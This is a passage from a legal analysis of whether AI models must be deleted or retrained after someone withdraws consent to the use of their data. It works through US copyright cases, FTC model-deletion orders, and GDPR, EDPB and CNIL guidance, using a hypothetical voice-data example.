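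The middle case has a further difficulty, since courts require a derivative work to add something original. In *Woods v. Bourne* (1995), an appeals court denied a publisher the exception for a piano arrangement of "When the Red, Red Robin" because the arranger had added too little to the song. An engineer who trains a model makes many choices, but software sets the weights, so a court might not find enough human authorship in them.

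### Voice actors who never agreed to a clone

The closest real case to the invented one is *Lehrman v. Lovo*, although the actors in it complain that Lovo exceeded their permission, not that it ignored a withdrawal. In 2019 and 2020, people working for Lovo, which sold a text-to-speech service, hired the voice actors Linnea Sage and Paul Lehrman through the freelance website Fiverr without saying who they worked for. Sage received $400 for what the buyer described as test scripts for radio advertisements, for internal use. Lehrman received $1,200 and a written assurance that the recordings were for "research purposes only". In 2023 the actors heard a podcast narrated in what sounded like Lehrman's voice. Lovo was selling that voice to subscribers as "Kyle Snow" and Sage's as "Sally Coleman".

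Judge J. Paul Oetken's opinion in *Lehrman v. Lovo, Inc* (2025) takes these allegations as true, as the procedure requires. Oetken let the contract claims proceed because the chat messages could amount to binding limits on use. Fiverr's standard terms allowed the buyer of a voice-over to use it forever for most purposes, but the messages had plausibly overridden them. A company's standard terms may therefore count for less than what its staff told people when asking for their recordings.

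The actors did worse on copyright. Sage could sue over a snippet of a real recording that Lovo had played to investors. Oetken dismissed the claim about training because the actors had not explained in their complaint what training was or how it involved copying, but he let them try again. The claim about the cloned voices failed outright, because copyright in a sound recording covers only the recorded sounds, and US copyright law lets anyone imitate them, however closely. This leaves a large gap for someone like the woman in the example, since copyright would cover her 200 files but not the new clips that sound like her.

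New York's Civil Rights Law offered the actors more. It bans the commercial use of a living person's voice without written consent, and Oetken held that it covers AI clones. Lovo argued that the one-year deadline for suing had passed, but Oetken thought the period might have restarted because the software kept producing new recordings in the actors' voices. A person who withdraws consent could use this to argue that each new clip is a new use and needs consent that is still in force when the clip is made. That would go beyond the ruling, since Lehrman and Sage said they had never agreed to commercial clones.

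The court never decided the revised training claim. In its *Memorandum of Law in Support of Defendant’s Motion to Dismiss* (2025), Lovo asked Oetken to reject the claim. Bloomberg Law's *Voice Actors’ Suit Against Lovo Paused Amid AI Firm’s Bankruptcy* (2026) reports that Oetken paused the case in late May 2026, shortly before a hearing on that request, because Lovo had filed for bankruptcy. Lovo listed assets of $245,224, a small sum to divide among the many voice actors the lawsuit seeks to represent.

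### A European refusal that comes after training

In the European Union, developers can often copy works for training without permission. Article 4 of the 2019 copyright directive allows text and data mining (automated analysis to find patterns) of works that the developer can lawfully access. Owners can stop this by expressly reserving their rights, using machine-readable signals for online material. A reservation made after training raises the same problem as withdrawn consent, even though the owner never consented.

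The directive has no provision on reservations made after a work has been copied. The most natural reading is that they apply only to later copying. If a developer copied a song in March, when there was no reservation, a reservation in June does not make the March copy unlawful, but it does stop the developer from copying the song again for the next model. The rule for files already on the developer's servers is less certain. The directive lets developers keep them only for as long as mining requires, so keeping the song for another round of training after the owner has refused seems hard to justify.

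A German case supports judging a reservation at the time of copying. The photographer Robert Kneschke sued LAION, a non-profit organisation that had downloaded a photograph while building a dataset of image links and captions. The Hamburg appeals court found for LAION under the mining exception. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Copyright Lawsuits v. AI Companies* (2026) listed the case as under further appeal in February 2026. A photo agency's website had carried a reservation in ordinary English, and the court asked whether software could have read and acted on it in 2021, when LAION made the copy, rather than today.

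A late reservation therefore does not affect the trained model unless the model has memorised the work. In *GEMA v. OpenAI* (2025), brought by a German music rights society, the Munich Regional Court held that the mining exception does not cover song lyrics that remain in a model. If that is right, owners of memorised lyrics can object even if they never reserved their rights. *Can Model Weights Become Infringing Copies?* (2026) dates the same court's ruling against the music generator Suno to 31 July 2026. According to Conventus Law, the court again treated a memorised work as a reproduction and did not require an exact copy.

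### How far the film analogy goes

A film and a model are alike in that someone spent money making each while they had permission, and other people came to rely on it. This supports letting the company keep the speech model it had on day 400 and letting customers keep their clips. It also supports limiting what the company can make next, because the American exception allows an old adaptation to be kept but does not allow new ones to be made.

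The analogy is weaker on authorship. Hitchcock's *Rear Window* added its own script, performances and images to a short story, and losing the film would have meant losing all of them. The speech company's contribution is mostly engineering, which it can reuse in its next model. Companies also routinely replace old models with newer ones, which viewers cannot do with *Rear Window*, so the case for keeping an old model indefinitely is weaker than the case for keeping an old film.

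The number of contributors, however, makes a veto like Abend's much harder to justify here. A studio can negotiate with one songwriter in advance and cut the scene if the deal collapses. The speech company cannot remove the woman's contribution from the model's weights in the same way, and she is one of many contributors. If the other million recordings came from 5,000 speakers and 1% of those speakers withdrew each year, the company would get about one withdrawal a week. Rebuilding the model each time would make it unusable.

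The analogy breaks down most clearly over new output, because showing a finished film again creates no new adaptation of the song, while the speech model produces new audio every time a customer types a sentence. If that audio counted as a new derivative work, the exception would not cover any clip made after day 400, and the company could keep the model but not use it. US copyright law avoids this result for voices only because imitating a recording does not infringe it. That rule protects singers who perform cover versions and mimics who do impressions. Congress did not write it with the idea that a company might have 200 recordings of one woman and a machine that can keep producing speech in her voice.

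## Why some regulators order the model destroyed

The copyright rule protects people who had permission when they made something. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency, has mostly dealt with companies that had no permission or got it by deceiving people. It has ordered several of them to delete their models as well as the data, a remedy lawyers call algorithmic disgorgement. European privacy regulators can also order models deleted, under different rules.

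Some regulators order a model destroyed on the principle that nobody should keep what they built on data they had no right to use. *Beyond Algorithmic Disgorgement* (Christina Lee, 2025) links this principle to two older practices, in which courts make wrongdoers hand over their profits and American criminal courts exclude evidence that the police obtained illegally.

Deleting the data alone would leave a company with most of what it gained. Suppose a firm uses deceived customers' photos to train a model for a product that earns $5 million a year, and the regulator acts after four years. If the firm only has to delete the photos, it keeps the $20 million and goes on earning $5 million a year. Having to delete the model as well would stop the income until the firm could train another one. The firm would still keep the first $20 million unless it also had to pay a fine or refunds, so "disgorgement"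 is a slightly misleading name for this remedy.

### Cambridge Analytica and Everalbum

The FTC first ordered a company to delete algorithms in November 2019. Cambridge Analytica, a political consulting firm, had collected Facebook data on 250,000 to 270,000 people who used an app and another 50 to 65 million who had not, according to Byte Back's *FTC Issues Opinion and Order Against Cambridge Analytica for Deceiving Facebook Users* (2019). Under the FTC's *Final Order*, the firm had ten days to delete the data and any "work product, including any algorithms or equations" that came from it in whole or in part. It also had to name everyone it had shared the data or work product with. The firm had already collapsed and did not contest the case, so the order had little practical effect.

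The next case involved a working business, Everalbum, which ran a free photo storage app called Ever. It used customers' pictures to improve facial recognition software that it sold under the name Paravision. The FTC alleged that the company had misled users about whether they could keep facial recognition off their photos. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2021) adds that Everalbum told users it would delete their pictures if they deactivated their accounts, but failed to do so until at least October 2019.

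Everalbum settled in January 2021 without admitting the allegations. The FTC's *Agreement Containing Consent Order* introduced the term "Affected Work Product", which covers "any models or algorithms developed in whole or in part using Biometric Information" from Ever's users. Biometric information includes recordings of a person's voice, so files like the woman's 200 recordings would count. Everalbum had to do the following:

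- Within 30 days, delete all photos and videos of users who had asked to deactivate their accounts.
- Within 90 days, delete the face embeddings of all users who had not by then expressly agreed to them.
- Within 90 days, delete the models and algorithms.

After each step, the company had to confirm the deletion in a written statement under penalty of perjury. It could keep something only if a government agency or a legal duty required it, for example as evidence in a lawsuit, and it had to tell the FTC what it was keeping and why.

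Under the order, users could prevent the deletion of their embeddings by consenting within the 90 days, but their consent could not save the models. The company could sort the embeddings by who had consented, but it could not separate out each person's contribution to a model.

The users who had deactivated their accounts come closest to people who withdraw consent, because they had joined, changed their minds and told the company. But the only thing the order did specifically for them was require Everalbum to delete their photos. Everalbum had to destroy the models because of how it had treated its users in general, and would have had to even if nobody had deactivated an account. The FTC could also rely on Everalbum's broken promise to delete these users' photos. Without that promise, the agency would have had to argue that keeping the photos was unfair in itself.

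### Chopra's argument

Rohit Chopra, then one of the FTC's five commissioners, welcomed the settlement because it made Everalbum "forfeit the fruits of its deception" (*Statement of Commissioner Rohit Chopra*, 2021). He called the order a course correction. In 2019 he had voted against a settlement with Google and YouTube over data they had illegally collected from children, which the commission approved by three votes to two. The companies paid a penalty but kept the algorithms that the children's data had improved, and by Chopra's analysis they still gained more than they paid. In another three-to-two vote that year, the commission let Facebook keep its facial recognition technology.

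Fines alone therefore may not deter a company that expects to earn more from the model than it will have to pay. In many cases there is no fine. Everalbum paid nothing, because the FTC generally cannot seek penalties for a first deceptive practice unless it has already written a rule against it. Chopra regretted this and wanted the agency to write such rules. Without a fine, the models were the main thing Everalbum stood to lose.

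He also had some evidence that companies respond to the threat of losing something. Illinois, Texas and Washington had passed laws on facial recognition and similar technology, and Everalbum took more care with users in those states.

### Children's data and shop cameras

The FTC has more power when children are involved, because a federal law allows fines against companies that collect data from children under 13 without a parent's consent. In March 2022, it settled with WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, over Kurbo, a weight-loss app for children as young as eight. The FTC alleged that hundreds of users who signed up as over 13 later changed their birth dates to show they were younger, yet kept their access. WW paid $1.5 million and had to destroy the algorithms it had derived from the illegally collected data. It could keep a child's data if a parent now agreed, but the FTC mentioned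 no such option for the algorithms. The company had 90 days to comply and again had to swear that it had done so, according to *FTC Takes Action Against Company for Collecting Children's Personal Information* (2022).

The settlement with Edmodo, an online learning platform, used a narrower definition. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Joint Motion for Entry of Proposed Stipulated Order* (2023) limits "Affected Work Product" to models developed with children's data that Edmodo had collected without the agreement of a parent or school. Edmodo could keep a model trained entirely on data collected with such agreement.

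Later that year, the FTC acted against the pharmacy chain Rite Aid over its use of facial recognition in its shops. According to the FTC, Rite Aid had to delete the images and any algorithms developed from them, and direct third parties to do the same. But Rite Aid had bought the system from another company, and Lee points out that the order may not have covered the model that caused the harm.

Lee uses the case to distinguish deleting a model because of how a company got the data from deleting it because of what the model does to people. The second resembles a product recall and doesn't depend on whether anybody agreed to the training, so only the first bears on withdrawn consent. Lee counts at least nine FTC settlements involving model deletion between the Cambridge Analytica order and early 2025. None of the five companies described here fought the deletion in court, so these cases don't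 show how a judge would rule if one did.

### OkCupid and Clarifai

In September 2014, Matthew Zeiler, the founder of the image recognition company Clarifai, emailed a founder of the dating site OkCupid to ask for data, writing that OkCupid "must have a HUGE amount of awesome data". OkCupid's founders had invested in Clarifai. According to the FTC's *Complaint for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief*, OkCupid then gave Clarifai access to nearly three million users' photos, along with demographic and location data. Clarifai paid nothing and did no work for OkCupid in return, and they signed no agreement limiting what Clarifai could do with the photos.

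OkCupid promised in its privacy policy to share personal information only with its service providers, business partners and sister companies, or where the law required it. Before sharing it with anyone else, OkCupid would tell users and let them opt out. Clarifai was in none of the permitted groups, and OkCupid did not tell its users.

The FTC started investigating after *The New York Times* reported on the photos in 2019. The agency alleges that OkCupid and its parent company, Match, spent years denying and concealing what had happened. Biometric Update's *FTC order bars OkCupid from misleading users about biometric data sharing* describes how the FTC asked a court in May 2022 to make Match hand over documents. The companies settled on 30 March 2026, more than eleven years after Clarifai got the photos.

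The FTC's *Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2026), which still needed a judge's approval, bars OkCupid and Match from misleading people about how they handle personal data or what their privacy settings do. It requires the companies to keep records and report to the FTC, but not to pay anything. It does not require anyone to delete photos or models, and it places no duty on Clarifai, which was not a defendant.

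Clarifai says it deleted them anyway. On 7 April it certified to the FTC that it had deleted the data, according to Reuters' *AI company deleted OKCupid user photos, data after FTC scrutiny* (2026). On 16 April it told the office of Lori Trahan, a Democratic member of Congress, that it had also deleted any models trained on the photos and had not passed the data on. Trahan called this "a step in the right direction" but thought the FTC should never have settled for less. An FTC spokesman dismissed the criticism as baseless and partisan.

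The evidence that Clarifai deleted the models is weaker than in Everalbum's case, where the company had to swear that it had done so. The public knows of the deletion only through Trahan's office, and Clarifai did not answer when Reuters asked how many models it had deleted or how long it had used them. Clarifai may have lost little by deleting them. A facial recognition model trained in 2014 would be worth little in 2026, although Clarifai would have lost more if it had used the photos again for newer models.

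OkCupid, which the FTC accused of deception, lost neither technology nor money, while Clarifai, which the FTC did not accuse of anything, gave up its models. Whether this result makes sense depends on how one reads the principle. If it is meant to stop people from profiting from their own wrongdoing, it gave no reason for Clarifai to delete its models, since nobody had shown that the company had done wrong. If it means that nobody should keep what they had no right to build, Clarifai had to delete them even if it was innocent. The two readings also lead to different conclusions about withdrawn consent.

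### The FTC since 2025

On the day of the OkCupid settlement, FTC commissioner Mark Meador told a conference that people view deleting data and algorithms as "the more extreme measures". Hughes and Whitford (2026), in *US FTC could be headed away from data-deletion remedies*, report that Meador kept all options open but wanted remedies that solve the problem at hand. By contrast, they write, deletion orders were common under Lina Khan, who chaired the FTC until January 2025. They also mention that a $10 million settlement with Disney over children's data did not require any deletion.

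These two settlements are a small sample, but the wider policy points the same way. The OkCupid case was the first privacy action under the FTC's general ban on unfair and deceptive practices since Andrew Ferguson became chair, according to Venable's *FTC OkCupid Settlement*. In January 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies to review measures taken under the previous administration's AI policy, according to DiResta (2026), *A Look at the FTC's Current Approach to AI Regulation*. In December 2025, the FTC cancelled a 2024 order against Rytr, which sells an AI writing tool, because it found that the order unduly burdened AI innovation, according to Ensor and Feldman (2026), *What Businesses Offering AI Should Expect From The FTC*. The Rytr order was not about training data, but an agency that found it too burdensome seems unlikely to order many companies to destroy their models.

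### 200 recordings in a million

Suppose the FTC had some reason to act against the speech company in the invented example and reused the wording of one of its earlier orders. The words "in whole or in part" would then matter a great deal, because the woman's recordings were about 0.02% of the company's training data.

| Order | What had to go | What the speech company would lose |
|---|---|---|
| Cambridge Analytica (2019) | Any information or work product that came in whole or in part from the data | The model, the fine-tune, the synthetic speech, its own copies of the clips and perhaps the error rate in its paper |
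| Everalbum (2021) | Models and algorithms developed in whole or in part using the data | The model and probably the fine-tune |
| Edmodo (2023) | Models and algorithms developed in whole or in part using data collected without permission | Nothing, because she had agreed when it collected her recordings |

The strict wording has a good defence. Any one person's share of a large training set is tiny, so if regulators looked only at individual shares, a company could deceive a million people and keep the model. A threshold would also be hard to enforce, since the company holds the records of what the model was trained on.

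But the regulator can avoid this by considering all the wrongly obtained data together. In Everalbum's case, that meant the photos of every user of the app. Chopra complained that earlier settlements had let companies keep technologies that "derive much of their value from ill-gotten data". That description does not cover every model trained on some ill-gotten data.

For withdrawals, the total would be the recordings of everyone who has left. If 1% of the company's speakers withdrew each year, then after three years in service, about 3% of a model's training data would come from people who no longer agreed. The literal wording would require destroying the model after the first withdrawal.

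Lee's main criticism is that deleting one model can damage many innocent businesses that built products on it, and may hardly affect the company at fault. The call centres that use the speech company's fine-tune, for instance, would lose their software although they never handled the woman's recordings. Lee also objects that a company's gain need not be measured against having no model. Without the woman's files, the speech company would have trained on the other million recordings and got almost the same model, so its gain from her data is probably too small to measure.

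The legal scholar Daniel Wilf-Townsend also warns that model deletion can be grossly disproportionate, because it doesn't depend on how much the illegal data contributed to the model. He wants courts to consider how culpable the company was, how much hardship an order would cause and whether a narrower order would be enough. Lee wants regulators to match the remedy to the harm, consider the remedy's effects on everyone who depends on the model, and have more remedies to choose from.

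A proportionate order could take several forms. A regulator could require deletion only if the wrongly obtained data as a whole made a real difference to the model. It could let the company keep using the old model for a fixed period while training a replacement without the data, which would avoid disrupting the call centres. If the model would have been nearly as good without the data, the regulator could fine the company instead, though the FTC would need the power to do so. Each of these would deter companies less than certain deletion, and the first would require measuring what the data contributed.

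### Withdrawn consent and consent never given

Nearly all these companies either deceived people or lacked consent that the law required. The speech company did neither, so whether the argument for deletion still applies to it depends on whether withdrawn consent should be treated the same as consent never given.

The case for treating them alike starts from the day after the withdrawal. Suppose the company had also copied a neighbour's podcast into its training data without asking. On day 401, neither the neighbour nor the woman agrees to the model, and the company earns money from both of them. If using people's voices is acceptable only because they agree to it, that agreement is now missing in both cases. The company also knew from the start that she could change her mind, and it could have planned for that, for example by training a new model every year. On this view, losing the model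 is a risk the company took when it built a product on a permission that could end, rather than a punishment.

Under the Kurbo settlement, WW could keep data it had collected unlawfully if a parent later consented. That consent only covered keeping the data from then on. It did not make the original collection lawful, and WW still paid its fine. By the same logic, a withdrawal would affect what the company may do after day 400, and could perhaps put lawfully collected data off limits, but it would not make the earlier training wrongful.

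People who think the FTC's remedy is about wrongdoing have a further reason to resist the comparison. Remedies for a wrong usually try to restore the position that would have existed without it. If Everalbum had been honest, many of its users would presumably have refused, leaving it with a worse model or none. The speech company was honest and the woman said yes, so taking its model away would leave it worse off than if it had never dealt with her.

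In practice, equal treatment would also make asking for consent less attractive. A company that copies recordings from the internet risks losing its model if somebody finds out. A company that asks for consent would face the same loss whenever a speaker changed her mind, and the speakers would all know whom to contact. A regulator could offset this by also fining the first company heavily, but the FTC often can't.

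The two sides disagree about whether running the model on day 401 is a continued use of the woman's recordings. If it is, the company needs her permission every day, and without it the company is like a guest who stays after his host asks him to leave. If the model is only something the company made from the recordings while it was allowed to, it is more like the dinner the guest ate, which he doesn't have to give back. The FTC never had to decide this, because its cases concerned companies that had done something wrong before or during training.

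The wrongdoing argument therefore does not justify deleting the speech model that existed on day 400. It could apply later if the company had promised that a withdrawal would cover its models as well as her files, because keeping the model would break that promise, much as Everalbum broke its promise to delete photos. If the form had hidden what the recordings were for, her consent would never have been valid.

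The company could also leave her 200 files on its servers and use them to train a new model on day 500. It would be using her recordings without permission, so the FTC's reasoning would apply to the new model as it did to Everalbum's. Even if the old and new models sounded identical, the company could have a right to keep only the old one.

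## What European data protection law requires after withdrawal

Under the GDPR, a company's duties after a withdrawal depend mainly on whether it still holds the person's data, whereas the FTC's orders dealt with companies that had done something wrong. Even if the speech company did nothing wrong before day 400, from then on it must stop using the woman's recordings and erase them unless it has another legal reason to keep them. These duties extend to the model if it contains her data. If the model is anonymous, meaning nobody could realistically extract anyone's personal data from it, the GDPR does not apply to it and the company may keep it.

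Under this approach, the duty depends on what can still happen to the woman. If her recordings are in the model, someone might extract them, and erasing them prevents that. Nobody has to decide whether the company deserves to lose its model, or how much of its profit came from her 200 files. People can keep using anything that contains none of her data, so the error rate in the company's research paper can stand.

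Critics can reply that the company no longer has her permission but still keeps whatever the model learned from the recordings. The approach also depends on whether a given model contains a person's data, and engineers often cannot tell with confidence.

### Lawful training and unlawful storage

Two parts of the GDPR seem to conflict. Article 7(3) lets people withdraw consent at any time, but withdrawal does not make earlier processing unlawful. Article 17(1)(b) requires a controller to erase a person's data after a withdrawal unless it has another legal ground for processing the data. The company could cite Article 7(3) to justify keeping everything it made before day 400, and the woman could cite Article 17 to argue that all of it should be deleted.

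Articles 7(3) and 17 of the GDPR cover different acts. Storing data counts as processing under the GDPR, just as collecting or using them does, according to the glossary of the Irish Data Protection Commission's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (2026). The company had her consent when it trained its model on the recordings on day 100, so that training stays lawful under Article 7(3). When it keeps the files on its servers on day 401, it is processing them again without consent, and Article 17 applies.

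The same reasoning applies to the model. If the weights contain one of her recordings, the company stores that recording for as long as it keeps the weights, and permission to train on a recording does not include permission to store it forever. If the weights contain none of her data, the company has nothing to erase from them.

Article 7(3) still has value for a company that may have to give up a model it built lawfully. It protects the company against penalties for the training itself and does not require it to undo work that no longer contains her data. This is substantial protection, though less than the American copyright exception gives a film studio.

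### Other grounds for keeping data

The European Data Protection Board applied these rules to research in its *Guidelines 1/2026 on processing of personal data for scientific research purposes* (2026). The Board adopted them for public consultation on 15 April 2026, so the final wording may differ. Under the guidelines, when consent is withdrawn, the controller must erase the data unless another legal ground justifies keeping them.

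The draft is less clear about whether withdrawing consent is enough to require erasure. One sentence describes erasure as something the person requests, while the next requires it after a withdrawal without mentioning a request. A company could therefore argue that someone who wrote only "I withdraw my consent" never asked it to erase anything, so it is safer to request erasure as well.

The speech company can keep some records. It may need the woman's signed form to prove that it had permission until day 400, and tax law may require it to keep a record of what it paid her, but neither is a reason to keep her recordings.

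The company would also struggle to keep the recordings by announcing on day 401 that it now relies on its legitimate interests. In the draft, the EDPB lists a change of legal ground among the changes that researchers must tell participants about, and it wants them told beforehand so that they can use their rights. The woman could then object, and the company, which had asked for her consent and lost it, would have to prove compelling reasons to continue.

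If the company ignored her and trained a new model on the recordings on day 500, Article 17(1)(d) would apply as well. It requires controllers to erase data they have processed unlawfully. In such cases a regulator can order erasure even if nobody has asked for it.

### The research exception

Article 17(3)(d) lets a controller refuse to erase data that it needs for scientific research, if erasing them would probably make the research impossible or seriously impair it. In the draft guidelines, the EDPB calls this a "high threshold". The controller must show that it strictly needs the data, have safeguards in place and consider the circumstances of each request. If it expects to refuse requests, it should tell people so when it informs them about the research.

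According to the EDPB, a project with data on many people may well be able to do without any one person's data. Refusing to delete data is easier to justify when a study has few participants and each matters a great deal to the outcome, or when researchers are following a trend over time and the request arrives before they have finished. In the EDPB's example, an institute studies the history of an open-source program, whose records include its developers' names. One developer has changed his first name and wants an entry with the old one deleted. The institute may refuse because it is studying who did what and when.

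The large-number example does not fit well with the reason drug regulators give for keeping trial data. A researcher who judged the 20 erased patients' requests one at a time would have granted them all, because no single one mattered much. Researchers could avoid this by considering the requests together, but the draft calls for assessing each one on its circumstances. Many drug trials will avoid the problem because the law requires sponsors to keep the records, and Article 17 has a separate exception for legal duties. A study without such a duty would depend on the research exception, under which the small Danish therapy trial would have a fair argument.

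The speech company would not qualify for the research exemption. The EDPB accepts that private and commercial bodies can do scientific research, but the work must follow the methods and ethical standards of its field, and training a product for sale does not become research just because the company also publishes a paper. Even if the training did count as research, losing 200 of about a million recordings would not seriously impair the research.

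Research bodies have more room to refuse a request to stop using someone's data if that person never gave consent. Under Article 21(6), a controller can reject an objection if it needs the data for a task in the public interest. No similar rule lets it override a withdrawal of consent. A volunteer who consented can therefore always stop researchers from using her data further on the basis of that consent, while a patient whose hospital records they used without asking may be unable to stop them.

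### When a company trained the model unlawfully

At the Irish regulator's request, the EDPB considered what should happen to a model if its developer had no legal ground for training it. Part 3.4 of the EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) distinguishes three situations.

| Situation | Effect on the use of the model |
|---|---|
| The model contains personal data, and the developer runs it | Regulators decide case by case whether the unlawful training also makes running the model unlawful. If the developer relies on legitimate interests, the earlier breach counts against it. |
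| The model contains personal data, and another company runs it | Regulators consider whether that company properly checked that the developer had not trained the model unlawfully. |
| The developer has made the model anonymous | The GDPR does not apply to running the model, so the earlier breach should not affect it. |

A company that takes over someone else's model should check where the data came from and whether a regulator or court has already found a breach. It must check more thoroughly where the model poses greater risks to the people in the data. The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to declare that they comply with data protection law, but the European Data Protection Board (EDPB) does not treat that declaration as proof.

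The treatment of anonymous models most clearly reflects the view that the duty lasts only as long as the personal data remains. A company that copies a million people's photographs without any legal ground and trains a model on them may keep using the model if it can prove that no personal data remains in it. Merely asserting that the model is anonymous is not enough to escape the GDPR. Under the Everalbum order, the company would have had to delete the model even with that proof.

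Regulators can still take that gain away. The EDPB adds that they can impose corrective measures for the unlawful training even if the model is now anonymous, and the measures it lists include deleting models. The EDPB does not explain when a regulator should order a company to delete a model whose continued use falls outside the GDPR.

A regulator can fine the company, temporarily limit the processing or order the company to erase the part of the dataset it used unlawfully. If erasing that part is impossible, the regulator can order the company to erase the whole dataset, the model or both, provided that this is proportionate. It can consider whether the company could fix the problem by retraining, the risk to people, the seriousness of the breach, the amount of personal data, and whether the remedy is technically and financially feasible. Christina Lee and Daniel Wilf-Townsend wanted American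 regulators to consider similar factors before ordering a model deleted.

The opinion concerns training that was unlawful when it took place, so it does not directly apply to the speech company. But if the company's model contains the woman's data, the company has been storing those data without her consent since day 401, and a regulator could use the same powers. Most of the factors would count against ordering deletion, since her recordings are 0.02% of the training data and the company had permission to use them. Retraining the model or filtering its output would be more likely, and the French regulator has set out when each is due.

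### The French test for retraining

In the current version of its guidance, dated 5 January 2026, the CNIL considers large language models trained on public sources to be generally not anonymous, so people's rights apply to them. The next step is to find out whether a given model has retained anything about the person making the request.

If the speech company offered the woman's voice by name in a menu, nobody would need a test to know that the model had retained it. Otherwise, the CNIL suggests looking for the person in the training data and then checking whether the model has memorised what is there. The company could give the model sentences that she recorded and compare the results with her files. It would have to do this before deleting the files, or ask her for copies. If the test finds nothing but cannot rule out memorisation, the CNIL wants the company to tell her that the model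 may still have retained some of her data.

An operator may be unable to find someone in its model. Article 11 of the GDPR does not require controllers to identify people just to comply with the regulation, but people can supply extra information that makes identification possible. The CNIL's examples include a username, an image and the prompts that led a chatbot to reveal the person's details. Such a response does not prove that the model contains those details, because the chatbot may have invented one that happens to fit the person or found it through a web search.

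Once the operator has found the data, it has to decide whether retraining would be proportionate. Under the CNIL's approach, it weighs how sensitive the data are and what harm their disclosure could do against the company's freedom to do business, which depends on how practical retraining is and how much money, staff, computing and energy it would take.

The guidance applies the test to two cases. In the first, a public figure asks the developer of a large language model to erase him from it. The developer may in principle refuse, because the model was trained on many public sources and describes his public role correctly, and retraining would be very expensive. In the second, an insurer's model reveals the financial settlement of a person's claim when a user asks certain questions, so the controller must in principle offer a solution. The CNIL warns that as methods for finding and removing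 data improve, companies may have to grant requests they can now refuse.

#### Batches and filters

The CNIL lets a company collect requests and handle them in one periodic retraining, rather than retrain for each person separately. A controller normally has one month to respond to a request, and can extend this by two months if requests are complex or numerous.

Retraining for several withdrawals at once costs much less than retraining for each one. If 50 of the speech company's speakers withdraw in a year and each retraining costs €500,000, retraining after every withdrawal would cost €25 million a year. Retraining every three months would cost €2 million a year, or €40,000 per withdrawal, and retraining once a year would cost €10,000 per withdrawal. But someone who withdrew just after an annual retraining would wait almost a year, far beyond the three-month limit.

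Under the CNIL's approach, the company filters the model's output until the next retraining, a form of output suppression. If the woman withdrew on day 400 and the company next planned to retrain on day 730, it would start filtering by about day 490. After retraining, it should give its customers the updated model, if necessary by contract. If retraining would be disproportionate altogether, the company can keep the filter permanently, as long as it shows that the filter works and that users cannot get round it.

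To filter out audio that sounds like the woman, the company would probably need to keep her voiceprint, which is one of the things she wants erased. A list of people who have objected is also sensitive, and the CNIL warns that blocking certain names can help an attacker work out who was in the training data. It therefore prefers general rules, such as software that detects and replaces personal details in a chatbot's answers. There is no obvious equivalent for a model built to produce human voices.

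#### How the test became softer

In an earlier draft, *Respect and facilitate the exercise of data subjects’ rights* (2024), the CNIL assumed that a company should consider retraining whenever this was not disproportionate to its own rights. In practice, that would depend mainly on how sensitive the data were and what harm their disclosure could do. The final guidance gives the company's costs equal weight. The CNIL had already accepted in its February 2025 announcement, *AI and GDPR*, that cost, technical impossibility or practical difficulty could sometimes justify refusing a request. The final guidance also drops a requirement to keep the address of every web page from which a company collected data.

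The CNIL says it aims to protect people's rights without preventing innovation. Its softer test is realistic for a model that cost millions to train and contains scraps of information about a very large number of people, but it is hard to reconcile with the GDPR's text where someone has withdrawn consent. The CNIL justifies the balancing by saying that the right to erasure essentially results from the right to object, under which controllers can rely on compelling reasons of their own. Article 17(1)(c) allows for such reasons when someone objects, but when someone withdraws consent, Article 17(1)(b) allows only for another legal ground, and the expense of retraining is not one.

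Neither of the CNIL's two cases involves withdrawn consent. The public figure never gave any, and the guidance describes the insurance customer as someone who had not objected. The woman could argue that the balancing test does not apply to her, and that the company must remove her recordings from the model, if it contains them, whatever the cost. The company could reply that its freedom to do business is a fundamental right in the EU, and that no court would require it to spend €500,000 to remove a recording that only an engineer could extract. Her reading is closer to the words of the regulation, but a regulator would probably accept a filter now and the removal of her recordings when the company next retrains the model.

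### People told in advance that erasure would be impossible

One of the CNIL's examples seems to let companies avoid the problem through their consent forms. It suggests that the organisations that need not keep identifying details for later withdrawals might have told people when erasing data from the model would not be possible.

The CNIL is explaining only why an organisation may delete names and account numbers that it no longer needs. It does not let organisations have people give up their right to erasure in advance, or let a company that can still identify someone refuse her request because she signed a warning. The speech company filed the woman's recordings under her account number, so a sentence in her form about the difficulty of changing models would not excuse it from trying to change them.

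Even an organisation that has deleted the identifying details must let people supply information that would help it find their data. The woman could send a sample of her voice, and software could compare it with the recordings. The organisation may use the sample only to deal with her request.

The CNIL requires companies that plan to rely on an exception to people's data rights to tell them beforehand that those rights are limited. A company that stays silent weakens its position, while one that gives a clear warning is harder to accuse of misleading anyone. But a rule that excuses organisations from identifying people gives them an incentive to lose track of people early. As a safeguard, an organisation must show that it cannot identify them, not just that doing so is inconvenient.

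### What regulators and courts have ordered

No regulator or court in the European cases described here has ordered a company to remove one person's data from a model's weights. The Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026), which covers enforcement up to March 2026, includes no such order either. The authorities have mostly acted before training, and a court overturned their one fine over the launch of a generative AI product.

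Italy's regulator, the Garante, fined OpenAI €15 million in November 2024, partly because it found that the company had trained ChatGPT on personal data without an adequate legal basis. It also ordered OpenAI to run a six-month public information campaign. A court in Rome annulled the decision on 18 March 2026 and published its reasons in May.

The reasons concern jurisdiction, according to the trade publication PPC Land. For a company operating across Europe, the GDPR gives the lead to the regulator in the country where the company has its main or only European establishment. The Irish regulator recognised OpenAI's Irish subsidiary as that establishment on 15 February 2024, during the Italian investigation. The court held that the Garante should have passed the case to Dublin. It did not examine OpenAI's other nine grounds of appeal, so nobody has ruled on whether the training was lawful.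 The legal scholar Theodore Christakis and the lawyer Giulio Monga doubt whether the Irish regulator can act on what OpenAI did before 15 February 2024, which could leave no regulator with jurisdiction over the launch of ChatGPT. When they wrote in June 2026, the Garante could still appeal.

In the same month as the Rome judgment, a Luxembourg court annulled a €746 million fine on Amazon. It agreed that Amazon had broken the GDPR but found that the regulator had not considered whether the company was at fault. The case was about advertising, but the requirement to consider fault would also help a company that had honestly and carefully, but wrongly, concluded that its model was anonymous.

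#### Stopping the training beforehand

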